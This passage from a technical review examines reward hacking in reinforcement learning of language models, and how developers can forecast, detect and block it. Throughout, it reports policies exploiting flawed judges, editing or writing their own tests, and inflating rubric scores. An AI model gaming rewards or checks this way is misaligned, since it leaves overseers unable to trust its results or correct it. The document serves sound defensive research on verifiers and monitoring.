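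Exploits can get into fine-tuning data without being deliberately planted. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles in a setting where it could also edit the test program. They kept the solutions that passed, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Several models had ignored the loophole in reinforcement learning, but after fine-tuning on this data they learned to exploit it within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, still almost never cheated. In a further test with three small models and a fixed amount of data, exploitation began later when cheats made up 5% of the examples than when they made up 10% or 20%.

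### Why exploitation began on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues used a hard set of problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, all on the hard set. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, it exploited the judge on the hard set but not the easy one.

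The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both sets, so the difference comes from how strongly GRPO reinforces an accepted exploit. An accepted response has a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones.

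Rejected exploits also matter, because training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time would do far better than the average response to a hard problem but slightly worse than the average response to an easy one, so training on easy problems would tend to remove it. A forecast that took this into account separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. However, the two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

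This creates a conflict in designing a prompt gate, because many recipes deliberately choose prompts that the policy sometimes solves. For web search, Chang and colleagues used prompts with one to three correct answers in eight, which includes the whole range where Lyu and colleagues found exploitation. Dropping such prompts would remove much of what the policy can learn, so it makes more sense to check them with the most reliable verifier.

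Easy prompts protect against exploitation only when an exploit can never earn more than a correct answer. This was true in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but not in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company's report on small-scale experiments. There, a one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under a list of requirements and received an undisclosed bonus, on top of the task reward, for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses by step 38 when the requirements were almost impossible to meet, by step 47 when the model met the requirement from the start, and by step 58 or 77 when it could gradually learn to meet the requirements. When every response already met the requirement, only the bonus made some responses score higher than others.

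In another experiment by Moya and colleagues, every run started with some exploits, but the supply of correct responses affected the outcome. When wrong responses made up 10% of the accepted ones at the start, correctness rose for as long as the researchers recorded it. When they made up 50%, correctness fell throughout while acceptance kept rising. The presence of an exploit is therefore not enough to predict that training will make the policy worse.

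### Blocking the predicted exploit

Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs on hard problems with one response pattern blocked. A program gave no reward to any response that showed the pattern, and the judge graded all other responses as before.

Two of the runs blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, so the restriction had targeted the wrong flaw. The other two runs blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. Exploitation then began just 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. Exploitation was measured only every ten steps, so 10 steps is the smallest delay that could have been detected.

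Exposure correctly predicted the new first pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting policy's average response 26% of the time, so the rewards barely reinforced the pattern and it stayed rare. The policy instead exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure.

Restricting responses may still be useful despite the short delays. With 14 planted patterns, another well-exposed one was always available, which may not be true of an ordinary policy. A broader rule could also have worked much better. Every problem had a whole number as its answer, and none of the planted answers contained a boxed result, so a rule that rewarded only responses with a boxed whole number would have blocked all 14 patterns at once. Rahman and colleagues' format rule similarly blocked every response with an extra problem attached.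 The broader rule would not have stopped the judge from accepting wrong numbers.

Repairing or replacing the judge can also lower the exposure of many patterns at once. One of the seven judges, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Even if every response showed one of these patterns, xVerify would reward only about one response per step. No policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a larger version of xVerify, and the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference check throughout training.

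A restriction that only reduces the reward for an exploit may backfire. Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but the model adopted "silver" more readily than before. The requirement also excluded many ordinary words, which made the task reward harder to raise, while responses with "silver" still received the bonus.

### Forecasting when exploitation will take over

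Exposure compares patterns within a run, where they all share the same prompt order, learning rate and number of responses per prompt. It doesn't predict when exploitation will take over under a different training plan. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this question with 325 training runs on programming problems. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing that instead of the real tests. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited this loophole.

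The initial rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. A policy that exploited more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach a rate of one half. The same policy also reached that rate at quite different times when the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt changed. The timing varied even between runs with identical settings.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another reason why exploitation starts at different times. They gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a policy against that judge. In six of eight settings the policy exploited the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began earliest when responses with the favored feature also tended to be good, so that training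 on the task made the feature more common. They measured this association over the first 60 steps of training, but developers could estimate it from the starting policy's responses.

The method that Deng and colleagues propose, SimHack, learns these dynamics from a few smaller runs and then simulates the planned one. It doesn't simulate a language model. For each prompt, it stores only the probabilities that a response will be correct, an exploit or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes $B_t$ from the current table of probabilities $S_t$ and updates the table:

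$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behavior, and $\beta$ adds new behavior. Both can affect prompts outside the batch, because an exploit the policy learns on one problem can spread to others. In practice, SimHack applies the update to log-odds instead of probabilities.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onset for a four-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. For one plan, with a low learning rate, both errors were zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached the threshold in time. Without that plan, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

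They also used the simulator to choose among orders for the same prompts. In real training, the four orders they selected delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy prompts, a common choice, led to earlier exploitation than many alternatives, perhaps because it leaves the hard prompts, where correct responses are scarce, until late in the run. A developer could use such a forecast to plan to stop a run before the expected onset, but this would not remove the loophole.

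The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method would have to avoid about three of the larger runs to save compute. This excludes the compute used to estimate the initial probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 prompts. That is about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as the larger model generated in an average training run. Someone choosing between two plans might do better to try both, but SimHack could save a lot of compute when there are dozens.

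SimHack also needs reference runs in which the exploit occurs and a program that detects it, so it can forecast how fast a known exploit will spread but can't discover a new one. Other forecasts come too late to help choose a restriction. For example, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) predicts the onset and severity of exploitation from signs in the model's reasoning and internal activations, but only once training is under way.

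### Searching the verifier for bugs

Developers can look for a verifier's false positives before they have a policy to train. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many malformed inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray generated faulty responses from templates and ran two verifiers on each, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. Any response that the buggy verifier accepted and the stricter one rejected indicated a possible exploit.

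Ray added checks one at a time to see which repairs mattered. A mathematics verifier that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. A check for contradictory answers made no difference. For code, checking returned values instead of printed output reduced the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

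A verifier can also have a low false-positive rate because it fails to parse responses. When Ray tested existing open-source tools, one accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A strict mathematics verifier accepted no wrong responses but could parse only 76 of 100 responses, while a more permissive one accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and could parse 90 of 100. An audit should therefore include both faulty responses and correct ones in varied formats.

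Ray planted most of the bugs and knew what they were when writing the templates, so the zero rates apply only to those cases. None of the experiments trained a language model. Fuzzing can estimate how often a verifier accepts a pattern, but not how often a policy will write it. The audit in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also used constructed explanations, though it predicted which kind of outcome a training run would produce. Zhang's check of the leaky MBPP tests, described earlier, captured both rates because it used programs sampled from the starting policy.

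### What developers can conclude from a forecast

A forecast is most directly useful for deciding which flaw to fix first. Developers can sample the starting policy on the prompts they plan to use, score its outputs with the judge, and repair the flaw with the highest exposure. They should then repeat the calculation, since the masking runs show how quickly another pattern can take its place. They can also use the forecast to reject a judge before training begins.

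Tests before training can't rule out every exploitable flaw. The main evidence for exposure comes from 300-step runs of one small policy, using patterns that other researchers had already described and that fine-tuning had made far more frequent than they naturally are. A larger policy may find exploits that nobody thought to test. A judge that looks safe on average can also have a single serious weakness. The newest judge Lyu and colleagues tested, a 35-billion-parameter model, rejected almost everything but accepted one of the 14 strings on 84.7% of problems.

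The level of 1.92 isn't a general safety threshold either. Each exploited pattern in the main runs had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it began spreading rapidly. A pattern with an exposure of 0.1 would earn 30 rewards in 300 steps, but 300 in a run of 3,000 steps, which is within that range, even if it became no more common. Prime Intellect found no frequency low enough to be safe. When the bonus went to the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100.

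Rare exploits are also hard to measure. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate their frequency by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit. It then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The group used fine-tuning on known exploits as a substitute for reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the true rate was about 0.03%, and the estimate was 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a cheat, which this method mostly misses. The trend in the estimates still predicted which exploits would emerge, but the test was easy because it mainly compared a model trained on exploits with models that were not.

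Even an accurate forecast goes out of date as the policy changes. Lyu and colleagues repeated the run with patterns A and B using another random seed, and B had an exposure of 0.9, less than half the lowest exposure at which the policy had begun to exploit any pattern in the main runs. The policy began to exploit A at step 50, as predicted. As A made up more of each group, the average acceptance rate rose toward A's 61%, so the rewards reinforced A less and less, while B's acceptance rate of 90% was still well above average. The policy began to exploit B at step 70, and by the end of the run B had replaced A.

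## What evidence would show that the restriction is sufficient

A restriction is sufficient if the policy can complete the planned run under it, learn most of what the developers want it to learn, and earn very little reward for wrong responses. A restriction can work as intended and still be insufficient. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy exploited, the block worked, but the policy soon began to exploit another pattern.

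### Five claims that can fail separately

Developers who call a restriction sufficient are making five claims at once.

| Claim | Test | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coverage test admits few uncovered cases | People label a random sample of what it admits | Share of admitted cases that the reward can't judge | The share exceeds a limit set in advance |
| The reward is accurate inside the region | A reference check grades the policy's highest-scoring admitted responses | Share of rewarded responses that are wrong | The share exceeds the limit, or grows with the score |
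| Training stays inside | A second coverage test, which plays no part in training, checks responses throughout the run | Share of responses outside, and variety of those inside | The share outside keeps rising, or variety collapses |
| Accuracy survives optimization | The same graders label responses from the first and last checkpoints | Change in the reward's error rate | The error rate rises past the limit |
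| Enough useful learning remains | A reference check compares the restricted policy with the starting policy and an unrestricted one | Gain in correct responses | Most of the gain disappears |

This division is a proposal. Researchers have published most of the individual tests, but none has an agreed limit, so developers have to choose limits before they see the results.

Variety matters because a policy can stay inside the region by writing the same safe answer every time. *ANCORA* (2026), a study of self-play on problems whose solutions a compiler can verify, uses "validity collapse" for a sustained fall in the share of outputs that pass a hard check, and "diversity contraction" for outputs becoming more alike while that share stays high. Developers who tracked only the share would miss diversity contraction. Uncovered tokens can also stay rare simply because training penalizes them, so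 developers need a test that training doesn't enforce.

Whether a restriction appears to preserve useful learning can depend on which model the trained policy is compared with. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in the training of other models. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised its score on hard tasks from 0.309 to 0.828, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised it to 0.830. On the main group of hard tasks, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.51. On new variants of the tasks, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Anyone who compared the final policy only with the original model would have seen a gain of 52 points and might have credited it to reinforcement learning. A restriction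 that removed everything GRPO added would have shown almost the same gain.

The same study suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the fine-tuned model had not mastered, its three sampled answers got identical scores. GRPO needs differences in reward among the answers to a prompt, so developers can count how many of the admitted prompts still produce different rewards. If few do, the policy will learn little from the restricted run, however accurate the reward is.

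### Labeled samples from the starting policy

The cheapest evidence comes from sampling the policy before training and grading the samples with the reference check. If the check finds no exploit in $n$ independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 4,000 samples, the bound is 0.00075. A training step with 256 responses would then contain at most 0.19 exploits on average, even if the verifier accepted all of them. This is a tenth of 1.92, the lowest exposure at which exploitation appeared in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. The 4,000 samples are only about 5% of the responses in one of those runs.

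This clean sample is fairly reassuring for a run of 300 steps but gives little reassurance for one of 3,000. At a constant 0.19 rewards per step, a pattern would earn about 58 rewards in 300 steps, and would need about 1,200 to 4,200 steps to earn the 234 to 804 that came before exploitation in those runs. Reinforcement shortens this time because each reward makes the pattern more common. The first patterns to be exploited in the main runs earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. Extending the relation that Lyu and colleagues fitted between exposure and onset puts onset at about 1,500 steps, although none of their runs lasted longer than 300.

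The calculation can also run in the other direction. If a run has $T$ steps of $B$ responses, and developers want a pattern to earn fewer than $R$ rewards at its starting rate, they need about

$$n = \frac{3BT}{R}$$

clean samples. With $B = 256$ and $R = 234$, this is about 1,000 samples for 300 steps and 10,000 for 3,000 steps. Developers who expect reinforcement to triple the rate should triple the sample. The value of $R$ comes from one small policy and will probably differ for others.

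These bounds assume that the samples are independent, which is often untrue. Lyu and colleagues drew their 4,000 samples by taking 16 responses to each of 250 problems. Suppose the policy always exploits the verifier on a few unusual prompts and never on the rest. Finding none of these prompts among 250 only shows that they make up less than about 1.2% of the total, so there could still be three exploits per step, which is above 1.92. In this case, sampling one response to each of 4,000 prompts would give a much tighter bound.

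Counting all the responses can also hide how little is known about the accepted ones. On one of the coding problems that Zhang audited, only four of the 16 sampled programs passed the original tests. All four also passed the extra tests, but that result is consistent with as many as 60% of the programs that pass the original tests being wrong. Hard prompts yield few accepted responses to examine, and an accepted exploit gets the largest advantage on those prompts. Developers should keep sampling on them until they have enough accepted responses to label.

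Even a good reward can fail a strict test by chance. Suppose developers will tolerate errors in at most 1% of accepted responses, and pass the reward only if labelers find no errors in a sample of 300. A reward with a 1% error rate would pass 4.9% of the time, but one with a 0.1% error rate would fail 26% of the time. If developers instead sampled 475 accepted responses and allowed one error, the reward with the 1% error rate would still pass 4.9% of the time, but the one with the 0.1% rate would fail only 8% of the time.

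After two checks failed, Zhang addressed this problem by requiring every later check to have a published calculation showing that it would pass at least 80% of the time if the method was sound. The two failed checks were meant to confirm, before the main experiment, that the labels for wrong programs were reliable. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. In the second, a closer look overturned 6 of 20 verdicts, and Zhang says this failure was predictable from the numbers in the plan.

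The reference check needs testing too. Lyu and colleagues compared theirs with a blind hand audit of 200 responses and found five disagreements. In all five, the check had marked a correct answer wrong because it was not in a box. Such errors can make exploitation look more common than it is, but they don't hide it.

### Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses

Training favors responses with high rewards, and developers can imitate this without training anything. They sample $n$ responses to a prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and grade only that one with the reference check.

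Labeling only the highest-scoring of many responses to each prompt finds rare exploits with far fewer labels than labeling random responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit that always gets the top score. The highest-scoring of 64 responses will be an exploit on 6.2% of prompts, so 250 labels should turn up about 15 exploits. With random responses, it would take about 1,000 labels on average to find one. The developers have to generate 16,000 responses to get the 250 they label, but this usually costs much less than labeling all 16,000.

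They can repeat the test with $n$ set to 4, 16 and 64. If the measured reward rises with $n$ while the reference score falls, the reward is inaccurate on the responses that training will favor. Selecting among responses in this way can reproduce at least some effects of training. In work that Zhang cites, self-play against a judge model inflated the judge's scores, and so did picking the best of several responses from an unchanged policy.

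Hou found that random errors hurt selection more than training, so after a bad result, developers should check whether the wrongly selected responses share a feature that a policy could learn.

A good result is also limited evidence, because choosing from 64 responses can make an exploit at most 64 times as common, and training can increase its frequency much more. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses would probably not show up in 250 labels. Selection also works less well with a verifier that only accepts or rejects, because all accepted responses tie. In that case, it is better to label accepted responses on prompts where the verifier accepted few.

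### Searching for accepted mistakes

An adversarial search looks for exploits without relying on the policy to write them. It proposes wrong responses, observes their rewards and builds on those that succeed. Ray ran such a search on verifiers with deliberate bugs, using a fixed pool of response templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. It found none in 100 trials against the stricter verifiers. After one round of modifying the successful exploits, every new test case was an exploit.

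Ray's pool was small, so searching a real verifier will probably take longer. To test a restriction, the search should cover only responses that the coverage test admits, since the others can't earn reward. Developers should also set the number of queries in advance and hold back some kinds of modification for a final test. Otherwise they may fix failures only on the wordings they have already seen.

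Searching for exploits can catch mistakes in a reward that its designers thought was finished. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek with a reward made of simple programmed checks. Before training, they wrote 28 attacks that the reward had to withstand. While writing them, they found three exploits in their draft reward. In one, fluent Greek text that contained no calculation got full marks. They responded by requiring an intermediate value in the reasoning, which is harder to fake than length.

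A search that finds an exploit shows that the reward is not accurate throughout the region, but the policy may never write that exploit. A search that finds none is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of response that somebody thought to generate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also had a fault that no attack could expose. One part of the reward silently scored zero because the training program never passed it the instruction it was supposed to check, and they discovered this only in a pilot run.

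### A pilot with three arms

A pilot trains the policy for a while to show what it learns to exploit. The pilot should have three arms, or groups of runs. The policy trains on all the prompts in the unrestricted arm, only those the gate admits in the restricted arm, and a random subset of the same size as the admitted set in the randomly restricted arm. All three arms use the same model, number of steps and responses per step, and a hidden reference check scores each arm.

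Suppose the gate removes 40% of the prompts, and exploits fall from 20% of responses in the unrestricted arm to 5% in the restricted arm. The random arm shows how much of that drop came from the gate's choice of prompts. If exploits in the random arm end at 6%, removing any 40% of the prompts would have worked nearly as well, and choosing them by coverage contributed almost nothing. If they end at 19%, almost all of the drop came from the choice of prompts.

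Removing data can reduce exploitation for reasons unrelated to coverage. If each arm makes one pass through its prompts, the smaller sets give the policy fewer steps in which to find an exploit. With equal steps, the policy sees each remaining prompt more often and may memorize answers instead. These effects also occur in the random arm, so the difference between it and the restricted arm isolates the effect of the selection rule. The random arm also helps distinguish useful learning lost because there is less data from useful learning lost because the gate rejects particular prompts.

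Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, so a gate that happened to reject hard prompts would beat random removal even if it used no information about the verifier. Matching the randomly removed prompts to the rejected ones in difficulty controls for this.

For a response restriction, the random arm should deny reward to as many accepted responses per step as the coverage test does, because any denial changes the advantages of the other responses in the group. If the verifier accepts two responses in a group of eight, each has an advantage of 1.73. If one of them is denied reward, whatever the reason, the other's advantage rises to 2.65.

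This proposed three-arm design goes beyond the published experiments. *Survive or Collapse* compared seven configurations, but none removed an equal number of tasks at random. In Python, the gate's effect on accuracy was too large for the amount of data to explain. Testing a gate with a smaller effect would require the random arm to rule out that explanation.

The pilot must also be able to detect exploitation. If none appears in the unrestricted arm, its absence from the restricted arm is uninformative. Lyu and colleagues included a judge that they had built to accept every answer that lacked a box, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. A run with a deliberately flawed judge shows whether the pilot is long enough and the reference check sensitive enough to detect a known problem.

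### How many runs the pilot needs

Runs that differ only in their random seed can end far apart. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned the same model three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two arms at the 5% level, developers need about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

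runs per arm, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With $\sigma = 4.4$, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per arm and one of 3.2 points takes 40. Detecting a loss of 1.5 points would take about 180.

In other setups, results vary much less between runs. Zhang used five seeds per arm and could estimate the difference in accuracy to within 0.6 to 0.8 points. Developers should therefore measure this variation in their own setup before choosing the number of runs. Exploitation is often easier to detect than lost learning, because it can account for half of all responses once it takes hold.

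Five seeds are a sensible minimum even for a large effect. If developers pair the runs by seed and there is no real effect, the chance that the restricted run does better in every pair is 1 in 32 with five pairs. With three pairs it is 1 in 8, which is too high to pass the usual 5% test.

### Verifiers held out from training

When no exact reference check exists, developers can use other verifiers that the policy has never trained against. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, recommend scoring the first and last checkpoints twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of held-out ones. The share of the gain that transfers is

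$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in score between the two checkpoints. If the training verifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.59, only 30% of the gain transfers. A restricted run might raise the first score to just 0.65 but the panel's to 0.62. Then 80% of the gain transfers, and the real improvement is larger despite the lower measured reward. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both changes, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training verifier's score has barely moved.

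They also recommend giving the panel the responses that the training verifier accepted at each checkpoint and recording how many the panel rejects. When they wrote, nobody had tested robot verifiers this way. Mahmoud and colleagues measured an exploitation rate for language models in a similar way. Their rate counts only new credits, so it reflects what training is currently teaching, whereas an average over all credits would include skills the policy had from the start. The rate is probably too low, because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three panel members reject it.

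A panel is still a substitute for the truth. This panel's members agreed with human experts only moderately well, with F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. A panel that applies the same rubric as the training judge also can't measure what the rubric leaves out. If developers use the panel to choose among several restrictions, they will tend to pick one that benefits from the panel's errors. They should reserve another set of verifiers or human labels for the final test.

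### Rules fixed before the run

Developers can explain away almost any disappointing result if they don't decide in advance how to judge it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set their reward, attacks and decision rules before the first training step. They also trained one policy on random rewards and committed to withdrawing any result that this policy matched.

| Measure | Before | Rule | Trained | Random reward |
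|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the required final line | 24.1% | below 10% | 2.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers that leak into the reasoning | 3.5% | at most 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Greek questions with Greek reasoning | 98.0% | at least 97% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Obeys an instruction to reason in English | 44.8% | at least 60% | 53.9% | 44.1% |

The last row comes from a separate policy that also earned reward for obeying the instruction. Its improvement missed the limit, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported that the behavior responds to reward but did not call it trainable. Accuracy rose by about 3.4 points, but they made no claim about it because changing the seed alone could move the score by 7.7 points. They trained only one policy per condition, so the results are encouraging examples rather than estimates of a typical effect.

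Training a policy on random rewards tests whether an improvement depends on the reward at all, while random removal tests whether a restriction's benefit depends on what it excludes.

They also listed conditions for stopping a run: a collapse in the variety of responses, responses more than twice their original length, a reward that rises along with the share of badly formatted answers, or any part of the reward reaching its maximum early. None of these occurred. Such rules are easy to apply but crude. The length rule would have stopped Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with both the weak and the strong judge, even though the strong judge's scores mostly agreed with the panel's.

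When a test fails, developers can narrow their claim to the cases that passed. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for equations, required its checking procedure to reach a false conclusion in at most 1% of cases and a correct one in at least 50%. With 1% noise in the data, the procedure was wrong in 20.0% of cases, right in 35.8% and undecided in the rest. The study therefore limited its main experiments to noise of 0.5% or less and did not claim that the procedure was robust. Similarly, Sagtani and Garg decided beforehand that a null result would mean "no detectable gain" at 60 steps and one learning rate, not that reinforcement learning adds nothing. If a restriction passes a 300-step pilot, that result covers only 300 steps with the policy, reward and set of prompts tested.

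### Whether evidence from before the run can be enough

Researchers disagree about how much developers can establish before training. Ray treats a verifier's reliability as something to measure before optimization begins, and Lyu and colleagues argue that developers can diagnose a judge before training instead of after a run has collapsed. A strong argument for this view is that by the time a monitor detects an exploit, the policy has already learned it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that fixing the reward then doesn't remove the exploit from the model's weights.

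Wan and colleagues make the main opposing argument. A common way to calibrate a verifier is to measure its errors on responses with known outcomes and add a margin that covers, say, 95% of them. That coverage holds for later responses only if they come from the same pool, and training against the verifier changes the pool. Continual recalibration can help, but its guarantee holds only in the long run, not for any particular stretch of training. Lyu and colleagues report a similar limit, as their forecasts predicted the first exploit but not the ones that later replaced it. Zhang found that an audit before training located the leaks accurately, but declined to conclude from the results that longer runs or larger models would be safe.

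The disagreement is over whether tests before training can cover everything the policy might later write. If every prompt has four possible answers and the developers have checked the reward on all of them, training can't produce an untested response, so evidence from before the run is enough. It is also enough if the reward comes from a program known to be exact. With essays or long solutions, unless the restriction keeps the policy very close to where it began, no sample from the starting policy represents what it will write after 3,000 steps, and developers need to keep checking during the run.

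The training reward can't be used for this, because it can keep rising after real improvement has stopped. Accuracy on held-out tasks can also fail to reveal the problem at first, as happened at low leak rates in *Survive or Collapse*. The monitor should therefore apply the reference check to fresh training responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper monitor for rubric rewards. They show the policy the rubric, have it write a response $y$, and compare how probable it finds that response with and without the rubric in view:

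$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big] \text{ per token}$$

The value is normally negative, and it rises toward zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric's help. Within each of four runs, the value correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Developers could therefore use it to decide roughly when to stop, without any outside judge. But because it measures progress toward the rubric, they can't use it to detect that the rubric omits something.

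How often to check depends on how fast an exploit can spread. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit took hold only 20 steps after the first, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the change. Labeling 100 accepted responses gives a 95% chance of catching an exploit that appears in 3% of them.

### How much evidence the stakes require

No published standard ties the amount of evidence to the consequences of failure. A clean sample of 4,000 responses is consistent with up to 750 exploits per million. That rate may be acceptable for a research model that nobody will use, and labeled samples plus a best-of-64 test might be enough evidence for such a run. If people will review the model's work before relying on it, developers should add an adversarial search and a three-arm pilot of the same length as the planned run, because reviewers can miss the same errors as the verifier.

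If people will act on the outputs without checking them, all of these tests and continued monitoring may still fall short. Showing that exploits occur in fewer than 10 outputs per million would take 300,000 labeled outputs with no exploits. At ten minutes per label, that is 50,000 hours of work, and the result would apply only to the policy that produced the samples. Developers who need this level of assurance would have to train only on tasks with an exact verifier, or check each output independently when somebody uses it, rather than rely on sampling alone.
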